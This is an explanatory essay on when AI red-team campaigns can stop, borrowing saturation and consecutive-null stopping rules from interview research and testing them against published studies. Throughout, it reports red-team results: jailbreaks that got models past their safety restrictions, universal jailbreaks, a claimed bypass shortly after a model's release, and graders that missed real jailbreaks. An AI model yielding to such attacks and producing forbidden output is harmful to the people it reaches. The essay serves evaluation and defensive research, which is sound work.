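# When Can AI Red-Teaming Stop? Consecutive-Null Rules from Interview Research and the Risk of Stopping Too Early

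## Saturation in interviews and the end of a red-team campaign

In interview research, saturation is the point at which further interviews would add nothing new to the analysis. Researchers can't observe that point directly, so they look for a sign of it, usually a few interviews in a row that bring up no new ideas, then stop recruiting and report that they reached saturation. AI red teams, which search AI systems for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, face a similar decision about when to stop after several sessions in a row find no new way to make a system fail. Such a run may mean that nothing is left to find, but it can also occur when the team stops slightly too soon or would never have found what remained.

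### Codes and saturation

In a typical interview study, a researcher talks to perhaps a few dozen people about one topic and transcribes the recordings. An analyst reads the transcripts and gives each relevant idea a short label, called a code. The analyst reuses a code when a later participant raises the same idea, and creates a new one when an idea fits no existing code. Analysts eventually group related codes into broader themes.

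In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), a study based on interviews with people who build AI systems, researchers tracked saturation code by code and did not count repeated ideas as new information. The last new code on techniques for promoting fairness came from the 12th participant. The last on stakeholder involvement came from the 24th, and the 25th and 26th added nothing. After 15 interviews, the study had reached saturation on the first topic but not the second, so stopping then would have missed at least one code.

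The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced the idea of saturation in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* in 1967. In grounded theory, researchers build a theory as the data come in and choose whom to interview next according to what the theory still lacks. Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017), in *Saturation in qualitative research*, quote the original definition, under which a category is saturated when "no additional data are being found" that would help the sociologist develop it. Before treating a category as saturated, the researcher was also expected to seek out groups that stretched the diversity of the data as far as possible.

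Later researchers kept the test of repetition but often dropped the duty that came with it. Saunders and colleagues describe how some authors stopped asking how well a category had developed and asked whether new codes were still appearing. Others asked whether participants were repeating what earlier participants had said, which an interviewer can judge before any formal analysis. This version, called data saturation, spread well beyond grounded theory. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) describes how it became the standard for setting sample size. Funders and ethics committees wanted a number of interviews in advance, and from the early 2000s researchers began to measure how soon new ideas ran out.

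Saturation thus became a reason to stop recruiting. *Dialoguing with algorithms*, a study of how older adults use generative AI in health decisions, had a preset rule to stop once three consecutive interviews yielded no new theme or subtheme. The 14th, 15th and 16th interviews yielded none, so recruitment ended at 16. In software engineering, by contrast, *How Many Interviews Are Enough in a Software Engineering Study* (2026) found explicit reports of saturation relatively uncommon in the papers it examined. In one of those papers, the researchers used the recurrence of codes to revise their questions, not to decide when to stop.

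Calling a topic saturated is a prediction about interviews that nobody held, and Saunders and colleagues point out that the only way to test it is to reverse the decision to stop. Some researchers seem to recognize this problem, since Saunders and colleagues found several cases in which a team declared saturation and then held a couple more interviews to make sure. Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate*, raise a deeper objection to attempts to define saturation in thematic analysis. On their view, codes come from the analyst's interpretation, so rereading old transcripts can produce new ones. This objection is weaker for red-team sessions whose outcomes others can check, though somebody still has to decide what counts as a new kind of failure.

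### What a red team does, and why somebody has to stop it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Unlike a benchmark, which puts the same fixed questions to every model, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing, for example by looking for jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safety restrictions).

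*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise in which 324 crowdworkers, recruited for the AI company Anthropic, tried to make an AI assistant behave badly. For each attack, a worker wrote a short plan and then held a conversation with the assistant, usually of one to four turns, picking the more harmful of two possible replies at each turn. The worker then rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The exercise produced 38,961 attacks. Reviewers gave each transcript in a sample of 1,000 up to two of 20 topic tags, which is very close to what an analyst does with interviews.

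Crowdworkers are only one source of testers. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises in which the teams consisted of handpicked experts, crowds or language models. Developers now combine these sources. OpenAI, for example, describes internal and external jailbreak testing of GPT-6 Astra alongside attacks by its own automated red-teamers. Companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they find. Governments test models too, and red-teamers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied for testing GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming works and found that 190 describe automated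 approaches, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) still calls manual work critical for finding new kinds of attack.

A red-team campaign has no natural end. Ganguli and colleagues call the space of possible harms "unknown and unbounded", so testers do not run out of things to try, and most campaigns stop for an outside reason. In their 2026 review, Feffer and colleagues found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks, as well as fixed numbers of queries and convergence criteria, which end testing once the results stabilise. Two of the exercises in the 2024 survey went on for six or seven months before release. Other exercises end at the first harmful output, a practice that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises because it leaves open what a user could do with that output.

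The release schedule also matters, because whoever decides that a campaign is finished may well have a product waiting to ship. Practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) described red-teaming as "the last pass", which comes when development is typically complete and any finding may force expensive rework.

A team that stops because nothing new is turning up is offering the stop as evidence about what remains, which a team that stops because it ran out of money cannot do. Interview researchers' experience is useful in the first case. Feffer and colleagues borrowed their practice in 2026, gathering papers for a review by following references until they reached saturation. The terms correspond as follows.

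| Interview study | Red-team campaign |
|---|---|
| Interview | Session: one unit of testing, with a result that the team records as new or not new |
| Code | Failure category: a distinct kind of unwanted behaviour or successful attack, as the campaign's own list defines it |
| Interview that adds no new code | Null session: a session that adds no new failure category |
| Saturated topic | Exhausted campaign: further sessions would add no new failure category |

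Red-team testers are the counterparts of interview participants in the sense that what a red team can discover depends on what its testers think to try, just as what an interview study can discover depends on what its participants know. It is easy to match the participant with the model instead, since both answer questions.

### No new failures, or no failures at all

Suppose a team has run 200 sessions and made the model misbehave in 70 of them, but every success in the last 60 sessions belonged to a category already on the team's list. Those 60 are all null sessions because they revealed no new kind of failure, even though the model still fails regularly. The interview rules are about this kind of result, a zero-novelty result.

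Many attacks can succeed without revealing anything new. In the exercise by Ganguli and colleagues, workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, yet some workers produced many attacks by filling in the same template. Feffer and colleagues noted in 2024 that testers short of time kept returning to risk areas where harmful output was easy to get. A team that wants to know when new discoveries are becoming rare therefore has to count them separately from successful attacks. For example, *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses separate measures for unique confirmed vulnerabilities per unit of time, how many of six threat categories the attacks reached, and how far each finding lies from known attacks.

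Many published claims are instead zero-success results, meaning that testers found no attack of the kind they were looking for. According to the cybersecurity company HEAL Security, Anthropic reported before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. A universal jailbreak is a single attack strategy that gets a model past its safeguards on all or nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. The claim covers only universal jailbreaks, so testers could have found any number of narrower ones.

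A red-team campaign with no successes is a single null run from the first session to the last. In one respect, this is a weaker result than a null run that follows earlier discoveries. An interviewer whose last three interviews added nothing still has a codebook of earlier discoveries, which shows that the interviews could bring ideas out. A red team that never succeeded has no such record, so its result could mean either that the model is sound or that these testers could not have broken a weak one.

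Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a result without harm is evidence of safety only to the extent that the same procedure would have drawn harm more often from an unsafe model than from a safe one. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on how often the failure occurs. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts that produced no harmful output. When comparing a harm rate of one in 100 with one in 200, this result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. When comparing one in 1,000 with one in 2,000, the factor is only about 1.3, which is very weak evidence.

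When a team reports nothing new, readers therefore need to know how many sessions it ran after its last discovery and how varied those sessions were. If the team reports no success at all, readers should first ask whether its testers would have found a flaw of the relevant kind if one existed.

### Two ways to be wrong about stopping

The statistician Chris Barker sat in on a call about a questionnaire for a drug trial. A contractor was interviewing patients to decide what the questionnaire should cover, and planned to stop at saturation, which the contractor defined as the first interview with no new concepts. Barker asked whether a single such interview might be statistical noise, and the contractor had no answer. The episode led Barker to write *Pragmatic Estimation of Sample Size for Number of Interviews for PRO development* (2023), in which he calls it a type I error to declare saturation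 before the interviews have reached it. A red team makes the equivalent error when it declares a campaign exhausted while failure categories remain unfound.

Barker illustrates the error with a well-known set of 60 interviews from West Africa. Interviews 13 to 18 produced a total of five new codes, so at least one of the six added none. A researcher who stopped at the first interview with no new codes would have stopped by interview 18, when, by Barker's reckoning, as many as 45 more interviews were still needed.

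Calling a premature stop a "type I error" can confuse people who come from security, where the term usually means a false alarm and a missed flaw is a false negative. Here the starting assumption is that something remains to be found, and stopping too early wrongly rejects it. A type II error is to carry on when nothing is left.

Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks and still missed whole categories. The models had been trained partly on computer code, yet the researchers observed no attack that tried to misuse the models' ability to write it. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, also found successful types of attack that were absent from the released data. Inferring exhaustion from the number of attacks would have been a type I error, but nobody had claimed that the search was exhaustive.

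Missing something by stopping too early is more serious in red-teaming than in interview research. A theme that only one participant in 60 would have raised is, at least in a representative sample, one that few people hold. The study is poorer without it, but a later study can add it. Rarity is much less reassuring in an AI system, because people search for rare failures on purpose, and someone who finds one can often reuse and share it. They keep searching after the red team stops, and can test a developer's claim of saturation as soon as the model is public, while an interview researcher's claim may never be tested. Within days of Fable 5's release, a well-known red-teamer announced a way past its safeguards, HEAL Security reports, though Anthropic disputes that the examples amounted to a real bypass, according to Kovacs in SecurityWeek.

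Results so far give little reason to assume that a red-team campaign has found every vulnerability. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, though the work became harder. For some kinds of request, a jailbreak took 40 times as much expert effort on one model as on another released six months earlier. It may be that no campaign can find every vulnerability, in which case the practical question is how many remain and how hard they are to find. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) concludes that monitoring must continue after release, since no amount of earlier testing anticipates every problem.

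Type II errors also do harm, because testers cost money and each extra week can delay a release that may be useful to many people. The developer feels these effects immediately, whereas the harm from a missed failure comes later and often falls on someone else. A developer therefore has some reason to accept a shorter run of null sessions than an outsider would.

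## The interview stopping rules and their record

Interview researchers have stopped after one, two or three consecutive null interviews (interviews that add no new code). Some set a minimum number of interviews before the count may begin, and others stop while a few new codes are still appearing. A red team could copy any of these procedures by counting sessions instead of interviews. Researchers who checked the rules often found that they missed a tenth or more of the codes.

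### Stopping at one null interview, or two

The shortest rule is to code each interview as it comes in and stop at the first one that adds nothing. The contractor in Barker's story was following this rule on a late-stage drug trial, where the finished questionnaire would supply the main measure of whether the drug worked. When the company's chief executive asked how many interviews were needed, the contractor said they would end at saturation. Barker asked whether the contractor would hold at least two more interviews to check, and the contractor said no. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration was little help because it does not specify a number and puts more weight on interview quality and patient diversity.

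Francis, Johnston and colleagues (2010) point out in *What is an adequate sample size?* that a second participant may closely resemble the first and mention nothing new. This rule would then end the study after two interviews.

Barker's example of a premature stop comes from *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (Guest, Bunce and Johnson, 2006). Guest, Bunce and Johnson interviewed 30 women in Ghana and 30 in Nigeria and coded the transcripts in batches of six. The first batch produced 80 codes and the second added 20 more. The remaining eight batches added 5, 2, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1 and 1. A researcher who stopped at a null interview in the third batch would have missed at least nine of the 114 codes.

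Barker's figure of up to 45 further interviews is somewhat harsh, because it counts interviews until the last code appeared. The Nigerian interviews added five codes, but the researchers judged only one new in substance. Two of the others adapted existing codes to women on a college campus who did not usually call themselves sex workers.

However, in the same data, waiting for a much longer run of null interviews would also have led a researcher to stop too early. Interviews 37 to 42 added no new codes, so a researcher who waited for three null interviews in a row would have stopped by interview 39 at the latest. Waiting for six in a row would have meant stopping by interview 42, before the last three codes appeared.

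The two-in-a-row rule comes from Coenen and colleagues' 2012 study of people with rheumatoid arthritis, which defined saturation as the point where two consecutive interviews revealed no additional second-level category, a coarser unit than a code. Guest and colleagues, reviewing such rules in 2020, object that the decision depends on only two interviews, so a couple of unusual participants can determine the result.

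### Ten interviews, then three more with nothing new

Francis and colleagues proposed their rule after looking at how other health researchers justified claims of saturation. They read 16 months of the journal *Social Science and Medicine* and found 18 papers that mentioned data saturation. In 15 of these, the researchers said they had reached it without making clear how they had decided.

Their own rule, usually written "10+3", has two parts, both of which the team fixes in advance:

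- The team interviews at least ten people, chosen to differ in ways that matter for the topic, such as age or region.
- It then continues until three consecutive interviews have added nothing. Only interviews after the tenth count, so the earliest possible stop is after interview 13. If interview 12 brings something new, the earliest stop moves to interview 15.

Francis and colleagues also ask for two independent coders and a graph of new ideas by interview, so that readers can see the run of interviews with no new ideas. They concede that the numbers are somewhat arbitrary and say that a more varied population needs a larger first sample.

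The minimum of ten interviews prevented an early stop in the first test of the 10+3 rule. Francis and colleagues applied the rule to interviews with 14 British family doctors about treating respiratory infections without antibiotics, from a study whose team believed it had reached saturation. They counted only shared beliefs, meaning those that at least two participants mentioned. On the advantages and disadvantages of withholding antibiotics, interviews 9 to 12 added no shared belief, but interview 13 added one. A plain three-in-a-row rule would have ended the study at interview 11. Under 10+3, the count starts after interview 10, so it had reached only two when interview 13 added the new belief. Across all types of belief, the original team would have needed at least two more interviews to satisfy the rule.

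In the second test, the researchers applied the rule as they interviewed relatives of people with Paget's disease of the bone about taking a genetic test. The last new shared belief came in interview 14, so they stopped after 17, with 35 shared beliefs. They then checked how the rule would have worked if applied separately to each of three types of belief. For beliefs about what would make the genetic test easier or harder to take, they would have stopped at interview 13, one interview before a new belief appeared.

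Francis and colleagues found this result reassuring. They compared the one belief lost out of 35, about 3%, with the 5% type I error rate that quantitative researchers conventionally accept. But the 3% is the share of beliefs that the rule would have lost, whereas a type I error rate is the share of stops that come too early, which here was one stop out of three. Three stops are far too few to estimate a rate. "Too early" also means only that a new belief appeared by interview 17, since nobody knows what an 18th participant would have said.

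For a red team, the initial 10 interviews in the 10+3 rule may be more useful than the 3 consecutive nulls that follow. The red team would run a minimum number of sessions, spread over different kinds of testers and attacks, before it starts counting null sessions.

### A base, a run and a threshold

Under the rules described so far, even one minor new code resets the count. Guest and colleagues wanted a more flexible rule that analysts could still apply with simple arithmetic. Their 2020 method has three settings. The base size is the number of early interviews whose themes form the baseline. The run length is the number of consecutive interviews the analyst then checks for new themes. The new information threshold is the highest level of new themes, as a percentage of those in the base, that the analyst will still accept as saturation. The researchers tried base sizes of four, five and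 six, run lengths of two and three, and thresholds of 5% and zero.

They illustrate the method with invented data, using a base of four interviews, a run of two and a threshold of 5%. The first four interviews produce 17, 8, 5 and 7 new themes, so the base contains 37 themes. The analyst then moves along one interview at a time.

| Interviews in the run | New themes | Share of the 37 base themes | Decision |
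|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 19% | Continue |
| 6 and 7 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 11% | Continue |
| 7 and 8 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3% | Stop |

The researcher stops after eight interviews and reports saturation at "6+2", meaning at interview 6 with two more to confirm it.

With 37 themes in the base, 5% is a little under two themes, so a run can contain one new theme and still pass, as happened with interview 7. A red team using the same settings could declare a campaign exhausted even though one of its last two sessions had found a new failure category, a decision that would be hard to defend publicly. Setting the threshold to zero fixes this and turns the method back into a consecutive-null rule. In the invented data, this stricter version stops after interview 12, but interviews 13 to 20 add four more themes.

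Guest and colleagues accept this risk because earlier studies found that the most common themes appear early. That is a reasonable defence for a study of what most people in a group think, but a weaker one for red-teaming, where rare failures matter.

### The rules in current use

Some health researchers still use the three-in-a-row rule. *Dialoguing with algorithms* saw new material fall off from the 12th interview and stopped at 16. *Caring Stress Management*, a 2026 study of Iranian nurses, found nothing substantially new by the 13th interview, held two more to make sure, and stopped at 15.

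In the smallest recent example, *Developing Clinical Leadership in Orthopedic Nursing*, Moldovan and Moldovan (2026) interviewed seven specialist nurses at a Romanian trauma centre. They defined saturation in advance as three consecutive interviews with no new code or theme, declared it after the sixth interview and held one more as a check. The rule could only have been met at that point if interviews 4, 5 and 6 produced no new code or theme, which means every code came from the first three nurses.

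Some details of the study support this. The department employed only 14 such nurses, so the sample was half the population, and Moldovan and Moldovan limit their claim to that department. They also worked from a fixed guide of 19 questions, which probably narrowed what could come up. But they had selected and invited exactly seven nurses, and they stopped after interviewing all seven. Meeting a stopping rule just as the planned sample runs out is weaker evidence than meeting it with more participants waiting. Red teams that book a fixed number of sessions have much the same problem.

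The 10+3 rule is still used, sometimes with a shaky justification. *Perspectives and attitudes of South African medical professionals towards active euthanasia* stopped at the minimum of 13 interviews because the three after the first ten added no themes. It justified starting with ten by citing the West African study for the claim that 10 to 12 interviews generally give around 97% saturation. But the 97% applies only to the 36 most common codes, of which 12 interviews had revealed 35. The same interviews had revealed 100 of all 114 codes, or 88%.

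*How Many Interviews Are Enough in a Software Engineering Study* calls 10+3 a commonly discussed criterion. It requires three consecutive null interviews after the first ten, but 189 of the 427 papers in the review had 12 interviewees or fewer, so those studies could not have met it.

### Barker's curve

Barker wanted a statistical basis for the decision and turned to the Kaplan-Meier curve, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. The curve starts at 1. Each time a patient dies, the researcher multiplies its current value by the fraction of patients still under observation who did not die. A patient who leaves the study alive is "censored", meaning they are left out of later counts without lowering the curve. If the last patient under observation dies, the curve falls to zero.

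In Barker's version, interviews replace patients, and an interview's position in the sequence replaces survival time. A null interview counts as the event, like a death, and an interview with new codes is censored. Barker reads the height of the curve as the probability that the study has not yet reached saturation, so zero means saturated.

The problem is that the curve reaches zero whenever the last interview is null, and only then. In a record of *n* interviews, a null interview at position *i* multiplies the curve by (*n* − *i*)/(*n* − *i* + 1), which is zero only when *i* equals *n*. Nine productive interviews followed by one null interview therefore take the curve from 1 to 0.

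A researcher who redraws the curve after every interview and stops when it reaches zero is following the contractor's rule. They will stop at the first null interview, which is the practice Barker set out to correct.

Barker also works through three invented sequences of ten interviews, but the published values don't match the stated definition. The table below gives the final height of the curve under that definition, then with the roles reversed so that new codes are the events, and then as Barker reports it.

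| Sequence (1 = new codes, 0 = none) | Null interviews as events | New codes as events | Barker's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

All three of Barker's values fit the reversed version, so the software appears to have counted new codes as events. In the second sequence, each of the last five interviews produced new codes, a clear sign that the study should continue, yet Barker reports a value of zero and requires no additional interviews. The first sequence ends with five null interviews in a row, but Barker recommends three more to bring the curve down to zero. Neither version supports that advice. Under the stated definition the curve is already at zero, and under the reversed one three more null interviews would raise it from 0.5 to about 0.62.

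The method would still be flawed if the coding error were fixed. A survival curve describes a group of patients who are all at risk from the start, but the twelfth interview in a study isn't at risk during the first eleven. Barker acknowledges a related problem, that the method treats interviews as independent of one another when they are unlikely to be. These problems don't affect Barker's definition of the error or the question to the contractor, but the curve shouldn't be used to decide when to stop interviewing or red-teaming.

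### What the rules leave behind

Guest and colleagues' 2020 paper tests the consecutive-null rules most directly. They took three finished studies of 40, 48 and 60 interviews, in which analysts had found 93, 85 and 55 codes. From each study they drew 10,000 random samples of interviews in random order, and recorded when each version of their rule would have stopped the interviews and what share of the study's codes would have been found by then. The table gives the median result for a base of four interviews. Changing the base size made almost no difference.

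| Rule | Study of 40 interviews | Study of 48 interviews | Study of 60 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run of 2, up to 5% new | 78% of codes | 79% | 64% |
| Run of 3, up to 5% new | 83% | 82% | 71% |
| Run of 2, nothing new | 87% | 87% | 69% |
| Run of 3, nothing new | 90% | 89% | 76% |

Waiting for a third null interview instead of two typically required four or five more interviews and added between two and seven percentage points. The rules did worst in the study of 60 interviews, which covered women in both Kenya and South Africa and had the most varied sample. In one random sample out of 20, even the strictest rule stopped after finding 60% or fewer of that study's codes.

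Guest and colleagues present these figures as support for their method, and they may well support it for finding the main themes. But with the strictest rule, at least 95% of the random samples from each study stopped with no more than 97% of the codes. Nearly all of these stops were premature, and so type I errors under Barker's definition, because the remaining interviews contained codes that the researcher had not yet seen.

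The test's random draws could pick the same interview twice, and the second copy is always null, so the rules stopped somewhat earlier than they would with real participants. This lowers the percentages of codes found. But the true shares could still be lower than these percentages, which are shares of the codes that analysts found in each study, not of all the codes in the population.

Other studies suggest that new codes keep appearing for as long as researchers keep interviewing. Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024), in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, re-examined five sets of web interviews with patients and doctors, with between 30 and 70 interviews in each. They defined near saturation as the point at which 90% of a study's codes had appeared, and true saturation as the point at which all of them had. Near saturation came after 15 to 23 interviews.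 True saturation came at interview 30 of 30, 47 of 48, 67 of 70, 33 of 35 and 32 of 35. Only two of the five studies ended with three null interviews in a row, and in another the last interview produced a new code. Because true saturation counts only the codes found before the researchers stopped, further interviews might still have produced new ones.

Squire and colleagues conclude that near saturation may be a good enough target. Many of the late codes were marginal, and roughly half of them applied to only one interview. But in four of the five studies, most of the late codes belonged to core concepts the researchers had already established, such as a source of information that patients trusted.

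The 10+3 rule itself did poorly in *Big Meaning* (Flanders, Nungsari and Cheong, 2025), which tested whether AI could pick out the richest documents from 2,530 Malaysian news articles about refugees. Three people coded 34 articles that the AI had selected and 18 chosen at random. The researchers then took the codes that appeared at least three times and counted each at its third appearance, as someone deciding whether to stop would have to. The random articles satisfied 10+3 once and the AI-selected articles several times, and each time many new codes followed. News articles aren't interviews, and these coders worked in very fine detail, so the rule might do better elsewhere. When the researchers counted broad themes instead of codes, the total did level off.

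Flanders and colleagues also explain how an analyst can create a plateau by accident. This happens if the analyst waits until the end, picks out the codes that appeared at least three times, and marks each one at its *first* appearance. If each document can contain a code only once, none of these codes can first appear in the last two documents, because too few documents remain for it to appear twice more. The graph therefore levels off at the end whether or not new codes are running out. With this method, both sets of articles seemed to satisfy 10+3, with nine common codes in the random set and 22 in the AI-selected set.

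Francis and colleagues appear to have counted their shared beliefs in the same way. Their graph for the family doctors shows 19 beliefs after the first interview, before a second participant could have shared any of them. If so, the final interview in each of their studies was certain to be null, and the run of three that ended the Paget's disease study contained only two interviews that could have broken it. A red team would make the same mistake if it counted only failures that two testers had found independently, dated each to its first discovery, and then cited the lack of new failures at the end of the campaign as evidence that it could stop.

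These tests all measure a rule against codes that somebody eventually found. A simulation can measure it against all the codes, because its author knows how many there are. Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation*, created 1,100 artificial populations of 5,000 information sources each, with up to 101 codes. The average code appeared in about 9% to 91% of sources, depending on the population. Van Rijnsoever sampled each population 500 times and recorded how many sources it took to see every code at least once in 95% of the attempts.

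With random sampling, the number of sources needed to find every code depended much more on how common the codes were than on how many there were. When the average code appeared in around 40% of sources, fewer than 50 sources were enough. At around 30%, it took fewer than 100. With 101 codes and an average below 10%, it generally took more than 1,000, and in the worst cases more than 4,000. The rarest codes raise these numbers because sampling cannot end until every code has appeared. The 10+3 rule can stop a study after only 13 interviews, which looks very low by comparison unless nearly everything worth finding is common.

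Van Rijnsoever's more encouraging result is for a researcher who chooses sources with some knowledge of what they contain. If every source has to add at least one new code, about 46 sources are enough even when the average code appears in fewer than 10% of them. Van Rijnsoever recommends this approach, and studies of fewer than 50 interviews then seem quite adequate. But the simulation leaves every source that adds nothing out of the total, so the 46 doesn't include the null sources that the researcher would have to screen out first. A red team that logged its work this way would greatly understate its effort and would have no null sessions to count.

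## Deciding what counts as a session and as a new failure

Three null sessions in a row could be three prompts that took a minute to send or a month of work by each of three experts. The length of a null run also depends on how finely the team divides failures into categories, how reliably it recognises a failure, and whether the model stayed the same throughout. A team that hasn't settled these matters can lengthen its null run without doing any more testing.

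### What one session is

Interview researchers usually count participants. Sim, Saunders and colleagues note in *Can sample size in qualitative research be determined a priori?* that researchers could also count the events or experiences participants describe. A red team has more units to choose from, including a single prompt, a conversation, a tester's day of work and a whole campaign.

Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts in one day, in ten conversations of ten prompts each, and the only new failure comes on the last prompt of the fourth conversation. At the end of the day, the run of nulls is 60 if the tester counts prompts, six if they count conversations, and zero if they count days, because the day produced a new failure.

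Kaur argues that what should count as a trial depends on how the tester works. If a team writes its prompts in advance and sends them all regardless of the answers, each prompt can count as a trial, provided the prompts aren't near copies of one another. But an expert who adapts each of a hundred probes to the previous answer has run only one trial. If the expert pursues a bad idea after the tenth probe, the other 90 may all fail for the same reason. A second trial would mean starting over with a different tester or, for an automated attacker, a different random seed. Kaur warns that counting probes as trials is the most likely way for evaluators to misapply the statistics in their own favour.

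One trial of this kind can still provide a lot of evidence. Kaur imagines an adaptive attack that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the attack fails once, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers to a fixed list of prompts, assuming the unsafe model would give a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and the safe model to one in 2,000. These rates are hypothetical, and few teams know their own. But the example suggests reporting the session as one trial and the hundred probes as a measure of how hard the expert tried.

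If sessions must be independent, a three-in-a-row rule takes a lot of work, because it requires three fresh attempts by testers who share no notes. Counting each tester-day as a session takes less work, but a tester who starts Tuesday from Monday's notes is continuing the same attempt. Even testers who never speak to each other may think alike, so their attempts may not be fully independent.

Published results can also mix up units. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Users receive responses, so the rate per response matters more to them, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

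### Who makes the categories

Braun and Clarke object to saturation because codes come from the analyst's interpretation. This objection applies most strongly to their own approach, reflexive thematic analysis, in which the analyst renames, splits, merges and abandons codes as the analysis deepens. In more structured kinds of thematic analysis, researchers draw up a codebook early and apply it to every transcript.

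Braun and Clarke accept that saturation fits the more structured methods, but suspect it comes too easily there because the codes are coarse. In a study of how African American men seek health care, for example, one code called "experimentation" covered any mention of research studies, guinea pigs or teaching hospitals. Once one man had mentioned guinea pigs, another who talked about teaching hospitals added no new code. When researchers take their themes from the interview questions, Braun and Clarke consider early saturation "virtually inevitable".

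Saunders and colleagues distinguish several meanings of saturation. A consecutive-null rule tracks only one of them, which is that new categories have stopped appearing. A red team that calls a campaign saturated could also mean that it has found enough examples of every category on a list it drew up in advance, or that it understands each category well enough to explain when and how the failure occurs.

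A study can reach one of these long before another. Braun and Clarke describe a set of 25 interviews in which Hennink and colleagues had identified the range of issues by the ninth. Some of the rarer and more abstract issues took 16 to 24 interviews to understand fully, and others were still not fully understood at the end.

Braun and Clarke's objection applies only partly to red-teaming, because other people can check what a model wrote, but whether they count the output as harmful still depends on the standard they apply. *Comparison requires valid measurement* re-examined ten prompts that an earlier jailbreak study had treated as violating OpenAI's rules on political activity. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the rules, answering two would clearly have been acceptable, and the other seven were borderline.

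Grouping the harmful outputs involves much more choice. Saunders and colleagues call saturation "a direct and automatic consequence of one's coding decisions", in reply to some researchers who cited it as evidence that their coding was trustworthy. Likewise, a red team can't use a null run to show that its list of categories was good.

### One log, three lists

Suppose a red team tests a bank's chat assistant and finds one failure in each of twelve sessions. The team will stop after three null sessions in a row. It could sort the failures using any of three lists of categories. The coarse list has two categories, private data and false information. The middle list divides private data into personal details and account data, and divides false information into errors about the bank's products and errors about the law. The fine list has a separate category for each type of data or mistake.

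| Session | What the assistant did | Coarse list | Middling list | Fine list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Revealed a customer's home address | New | New | New |
| 2 | Quoted the wrong overdraft fee | New | New | New |
| 3 | Revealed a customer's phone number | Null | Null | New |
| 4 | Revealed an account balance | Null | New | New |
| 5 | Misstated the tax on savings interest | Null: stop | New | New |
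| 6 | Quoted the wrong overdraft fee | | Null | Null |
| 7 | Revealed a customer's recent payments | | Null | New |
| 8 | Revealed a customer's home address | | Null: stop | Null |
| 9 | Told a fraud victim that they had no right to a refund | | | New |
| 10 | Quoted the wrong overdraft fee | | | Null |
| 11 | Revealed an account balance | | | Null |
| 12 | Misstated the tax on savings interest | | | Null: stop |

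The same rule ends the campaign at session 5, 8 or 12, depending on the team's list of failure categories. Only a team with the fine list reaches session 9 and finds what may be the worst failure in the log. Yet by their own standards, teams with the other lists did not stop too early (a type I error), because the later sessions contain no category that would be new to them.

Merging categories can never make the rule stop later, because a session that adds no new fine category cannot add a new coarse one. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,882 messages from undergraduates' chat histories into 42 subcategories under five main categories, and continued until no new subcategories appeared. They would probably have finished much sooner if they had waited only for new main categories to stop appearing.

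A list can also be too detailed. If the bank's team treated each customer's address as a separate category, it could find a "new" failure for every customer. Two failures can reasonably count as different if they need different fixes or differ greatly in the harm they do. By that test, a leaked address and a leaked phone number could share a category, while a wrong overdraft fee and bad advice to a fraud victim would need separate ones.

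In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models with combinations of 67 basic techniques, which allow more than 100 million distinct attacks. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Against the model Grok 4.5, 1,000 random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks, and 500 combinations guided by experts produced 385. The experts' attacks did best in the same areas as the random ones, and Timm and colleagues concluded that the experts were exploiting the same weak points more effectively. Most of the experts' combinations therefore found a new failure if each jailbreak counts as one, but almost none did if only a new weak point counts.

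Teams may also revise their lists as they learn. Sim and colleagues similarly argue that an interviewer's idea of what counts as an instance of a theme can change during a study. If the bank's team decided after session 9 to merge payments with balances and refund rights with tax, sessions 6 to 9 would all become null, and the team would find that it could have stopped at session 8. Merging categories late can therefore end a campaign without further testing.

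### Graders that miss failures

A session also looks null when the model fails and nobody notices. Red teams often use another language model as a grader to decide which attacks succeeded. When Timm and colleagues checked their grader against 600 human labels, it had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks overall, 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. It had wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the other answers.

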